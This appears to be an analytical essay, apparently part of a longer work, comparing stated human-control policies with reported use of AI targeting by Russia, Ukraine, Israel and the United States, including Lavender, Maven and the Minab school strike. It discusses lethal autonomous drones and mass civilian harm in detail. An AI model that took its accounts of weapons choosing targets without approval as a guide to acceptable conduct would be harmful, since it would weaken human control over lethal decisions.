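Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States have all used AI to find or hit targets since 2022. Journalists, UN investigators and rival intelligence services have published enough about each country to compare what its government says about human control with what its forces reportedly did. Some of these comparisons are much firmer than others, because the evidence ranges from wrecked drones to accounts from anonymous officers.

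### Russia's V2U and its drones on cables

A Russian defence official promised in 2023 that AI would never have the right to use weapons. Russia appears to have broken that promise with the V2U, a loitering munition it first deployed in February 2025. According to Just Security, the drone can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Like the version of the fictional Plover that searches its area with no link, it leaves nobody time to approve the strike, because the last human decision is the launch.

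The claim comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless. But the agency also examined wrecks and published a list of parts, including an onboard computer capable of running image recognition. Some of the drones reportedly carried a modem for mobile phone networks, so an operator might have been able to intervene where there was coverage. Although the parts show what the V2U could do, they don't show how its crews set it up.

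The Lieber Institute instead reports that Russia uses machine vision for navigation and recognition, while a human commander makes the final decision to attack. Both accounts could be true if that decision is the order to launch, which is how Russia describes responsibility in its UN papers. There is no public record of how often the V2U has hit the wrong target.

At the other extreme, Russia's fibre-optic drones each trail a thin cable to an operator, who steers by live video. An enemy can't jam the cable, so the operator can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at any moment. This satisfies "timely intervention", one of the means of control on Russia's UN list, about as well as any weapon could. The operator also has several minutes of flight to decide whether to strike.

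Russian operators have used that control to hunt civilians, a practice known as a "human safari". The Lieber Institute cites UN figures of 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025. The total was 120% higher than in 2024 and includes casualties from both cable-guided and radio-controlled drones, on both sides of the front. In an earlier UN count, which ran to April 2025, about nine in ten casualties were in Ukrainian-held territory.

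In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province were crimes against humanity. Its evidence included interviews with survivors and videos filmed by the drones, some of which had appeared on Russian Telegram channels. This is the best evidence in any of the four cases because the videos show what the operators could see before they attacked.

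### Ukraine's terminal guidance and Operation Spiderweb

V-Dem classifies Ukraine as an electoral autocracy, and the country has postponed elections under martial law. Its government and most of its allies consider it a democracy under invasion. Either way, it has a strong reason to remove steps that need a human operator, because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just as a drone descends towards its target.

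Ukrainian engineers' main answer to lost drone links is terminal guidance, in which the operator locks on to a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. A 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar estimated that 10–20% of drones hit their targets under manual control, compared with 70–80% with autonomous navigation. The operator still chooses the target but may be unable to change the decision after locking on. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to arrive. If a civilian car pulls up next to the target in that time and the link is down, the operator cannot abort the strike.

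Ukraine used a similar arrangement in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when it smuggled quadcopters into Russia on lorries and attacked bombers at several airfields. President Zelensky said Ukraine had used 117 drones and as many operators. According to Just Security, the operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could also adjust its course after losing its signal, rank targets with its own computer vision, and detonate on impact.

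Whether Spiderweb's drones were autonomous depends on when they lost contact with their pilots. If the pilot had already chosen a particular bomber, the drone was semi-autonomous by American definitions. If the drone chose among the parked aircraft itself, its classification depends on whether a row of bombers counts as a "specific target group". The public accounts come mostly from the Ukrainian security service, which had reason to present the operation favorably, and they don't establish how many drones completed their attacks without a pilot's control.

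Whether or not a person confirmed each target, the location did much to spare civilians, because few of them drive around a bomber base.

Ukraine has also tried removing the operator. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called fully autonomous attack drones a "logical and inevitable next step". Later that year the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked some of them on a small scale without human oversight. Saker has a reason to exaggerate what its product can do, so its claim is no more reliable than the one about the V2U.

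People may have stayed involved because the machines perform poorly. A Ukrainian drone maker named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half the targets because the enemy camouflages them. The article also cites the risk of collateral damage as a reason for Ukrainian companies' caution. Poor performance will become less of a reason as the software improves, but the concern about collateral damage might last longer, especially since many civilians near the front are Ukrainian citizens.

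The Lieber Institute judges Ukraine's use of AI to be more restrained than Russia's and generally consistent with humanitarian law. It offers much less detail for that judgment than for its criticism of Russia.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel publishes no general rule on autonomous weapons, so the only source for its stated policy is the army's replies to journalists. The army says that AI systems are tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target is lawful, and that commanders reject strikes when they expect excessive harm to civilians.

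Israeli intelligence officers have described how the military used AI to help choose targets in Gaza. Their accounts are best known from a 2024 investigation by *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which interviewed six officers who had served in the war. They described two decision-support systems. The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender scores nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant.

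Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said before the war that intelligence staff once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day. According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in the war's first weeks. The army approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct.

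One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one analyst could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

Checking that each marked person was a man would catch few of these mistakes. If one in twenty of the wrongly marked people was a woman, removing the women would lower the share of errors on the list from 10% to about 9.5%. A reviewer who had time to look at other intelligence and caught half the errors would lower it to about 5%.

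The officers also said the army changed the system's objective. The number of targets depended on the minimum score the army required and on whom it counted as a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system began to return police officers and civil defence workers as targets. This is the clearest public example of a force adjusting a confidence threshold and a target class in wartime, and no Israeli legislator is known to have seen either setting.

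The same officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant and, in several cases, more than 100 for a senior commander. *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported separately in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the attack.

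The army denies the central claim about Lavender. It says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. The two sides may partly be describing the same software, since a database that combines several sources can easily produce a score. They disagree more seriously about the review, because the army says it requires an independent examination of each target, which would be hard to do in 20 seconds.

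The limits on civilian losses are the best supported of these claims, because two investigations reported similar figures. The 20-second review and the 10% error rate depend on the accounts of a few anonymous officers. The UN human rights office found that women and children made up nearly 70% of the deaths it had verified from the war's first six months, but its count covers all kinds of attack, so it doesn't measure Lavender's contribution.

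### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The American Maven Smart System grew out of the Pentagon's drone-video programme and combines data from satellites, radar and other sources on one screen. In the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

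A person was supposed to decide on every target. Under American doctrine, commanders choose whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Before deciding, they can order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

The Pentagon hasn't disclosed how long these decisions took. Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but commanders didn't necessarily have only 86 seconds for each, because several teams can work at once and planners had prepared many fixed targets beforehand. In testimony to a House committee, Stanley (2026), a Pentagon official, presented the faster coordination of targeting in the region as a success and reported a four-fold increase in users.

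Maven's record before this war was mixed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since.

Higher accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers going home. The US military rejected his account. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to decide who was in it, a decision they might never have faced without the detection.

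Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The headline refers to increased harm, but the evidence that Maven caused it is weak, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

### The school in Minab

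The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base and stood in the same walled compound. According to AP's (2026) reconstruction of the morning of 28 February, staff telephoned parents to collect their children when they heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, and many pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike at about 10:45. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media usually give the death toll as 168.

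The likely cause is an outdated database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Reviewers later looked at the building several times without correcting the record.

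Commanders may also have been warned. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission similarly found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. The US military denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and neither government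 cooperated fully with the mission.

The missile therefore did what its operators had specified. They had the wrong description of the building, so a more accurate missile or a better abort function would not have helped. A recent photograph might have helped, since the mission called the school "clearly identifiable".

### What remains disputed about Minab

AI's role in the strike is unsettled. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the error, explaining that AI was mostly useful for unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have chosen a fixed base in advance. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* says that Claude doesn't directly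 create targets, and that investigators examined whether AI was to blame.

The old record is enough to explain the error without AI. But Maven could have contributed, either by ranking a target from the faulty record or by allowing so many strikes that nobody checked every target. Deciding between these explanations would require the log of how the target moved through the system, which the Pentagon hasn't released.

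The US government hasn't formally accepted responsibility either, and in June President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Just Security describes the Pentagon's inquiry as administrative, and the investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version in April. On 19 May the regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee that the case was complex because the school was on an active missile base (Stewart and Zengerle (2026), in *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*).

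Cohen's sources said that the military also hadn't ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One source attributed this to "damage control", but an American official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the assessment.

In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. It seems not to have released them by early December. If officials planned around the elections, they must have expected some voters to care. That supports the first half of the accountability argument, that civilian deaths are politically damaging. But the officials limited the damage by hiding the facts, at least until people had voted.

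Critics also blame earlier policy. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a civilian protection programme in 2025, lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of target. A former official told AP that cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection office had stopped it from updating the lists of protected sites. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began.

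These cuts can't have created the error, which dates from 2019 or before, but they probably removed one of the last chances to catch it. The former official said the lists were already out of date when he worked there. Since the strike, Central Command has reportedly tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*). An automatic comparison with ordinary online maps could well have flagged the school.

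### Stated control and reported practice

| System | Stated human control | Reported human step | Time for it | Known errors or harm | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, Russia | AI never has the right to use weapons | Launch only | None after launch | Not public | Recovered parts, but described by the enemy |
| Fibre-optic drones, Russia | Operators can intervene and deactivate | Operator steers until impact | Minutes | Deliberate attacks on civilians | Strong: video, survivors and UN investigators |
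| Terminal guidance and Spiderweb, Ukraine | No detailed public rule | Operator selects the target; software may finish alone | The flight up to lock-on | Error rates not public | Official and company accounts |
| Lavender, Israel | Analysts check each target independently | Analyst approves a name | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | About 10% of names wrong in a sample | Anonymous officers; the army denies it |
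| The Gospel, Israel | As above | Analyst and commander approve a building | Not public | Not public | Anonymous officers and some official statements |
| Maven, United States | Commanders decide on every strike | Commander approves; vetting is optional | Not public | A school struck because of old data, with AI's role unsettled | Several news investigations and a UN mission; official findings withheld |

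### Whether a human in the loop predicts lawful targeting

People were in the loop in nearly all of these cases, which range from strikes on bombers at an airfield to strikes that hit children in a classroom. Operators who steer drones by cable have the most control, and they are responsible for some of the clearest crimes. So a human in the loop does not guarantee lawful targeting, and a promise to keep one is weak evidence of how a force will behave.

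This evidence doesn't establish that human control makes no difference. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare strikes the same force made in similar places with and without human approval. The V2U is the only system in the table that may routinely attack without approval, and nobody has published a list of what it hit. These wars therefore don't show whether an autonomous weapon could be better or much worse than a hurried analyst.

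How people review an AI system's output seems to matter more than whether they review it at all. To be useful, a reviewer needs information from outside the system, enough time to use it and the authority to reject the system's recommendations. The Spiderweb pilots could see the aircraft. The analysts using Lavender reportedly checked little beyond the target's sex, and the commanders in the Iran war had a warning but were in a hurry. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses likewise argued that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

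None of this restrains someone who wants to kill civilians. The Republican senator John Kennedy called Minab a mistake and said that other countries, "like Russia", do such things intentionally. Lawfare accepts the difference but points out that a mistake doesn't excuse a force that failed to take precautions, such as keeping its no-strike lists current. The difference matters for weapon design because the two problems need different remedies. Better data and slower approvals could have saved the school in Minab, but protecting the cyclists and bus passengers of Kherson required commanders who would stop and punish the operators.

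### Failures that outsiders can see

The available evidence is uneven, which makes democracies look worse. Israeli officers talked to Israeli journalists, and American officials leaked the findings on Minab to several competing newsrooms within two weeks. Almost nothing comparable has come from inside the Russian military, where people can be imprisoned for up to 15 years under a 2022 law for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. The public information about the V2U comes from Ukraine. If a Russian strike relied on a database entry as old as the one for Minab, outsiders would probably see the damage but not learn about the entry.

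Some facts about a war stay hidden even where the press is free. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that senior legislators lacked basic information about AI use during the Iran war. Israel has kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently. Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, which made the Minab victims harder to identify.

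Democracies sometimes publish evidence against themselves. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), though its count left out deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Russia isn't known to publish any such count for Ukraine. A researcher who counted only admitted errors would therefore rank the more honest government as more dangerous.

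### Whether war or regime type explains the differences

The Israeli case is the best evidence that wartime pressure changes the limits a state sets. According to *The New York Times*, the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths on the day of Hamas's attack. Israel's institutions did not change that day, so regime type can't explain the loosening, though it might explain how strict the limits were before the attack.

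Jamming has had a similar effect on both sides in Ukraine. Each has built drones that can finish an attack without an operator, and each has at least one system that reportedly selects its own targets. V-Dem puts Russia and Ukraine in the same regime category, which could also explain the similarity, but only jamming gives a direct reason for the design.

Pressure explains the treatment of civilians much less well. Ukraine is the country under invasion, yet UN investigators have not documented a Ukrainian campaign of hunting civilians like Russia's in Kherson. Regime type, at least as V-Dem's categories measure it, can't explain the contrast either. Plausible explanations include Ukraine's freer press, its dependence on Western allies and its fighting mostly on its own land.

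The United States fits the pressure explanation worst. Nobody had invaded it, and it chose the date the war began. Its commanders were in a hurry partly because their own plan called for hitting so many targets at once. Civilian protections had begun to loosen a year earlier under a newly elected administration, while Congress's power over the executive was weakening by V-Dem's measure. The loosening could therefore be an effect of democratic erosion or of an ordinary election result.

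The United States had made an earlier mistake in Kabul in August 2021, when a drone crew watched a man's car for about eight hours before a strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The country was then a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data, and the crew made the mistake despite having far more time than anyone using Lavender. The Pentagon admitted it in less than a month, but nine months after the Minab strike it had still not admitted that mistake. On this evidence, stronger institutions did more to bring out the truth than to prevent the strike. However, two cases can't establish a rule, and the ongoing war with Iran could have complicated an admission after Minab.

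China would be the most useful case to add because it is a closed autocracy with advanced military AI, but it has fought no comparable war recently. In its deadliest clash of recent decades, with India in 2020, soldiers fought with clubs and stones. The PLA's own leaders may not know whether it would keep commanders in charge of each strike in combat.
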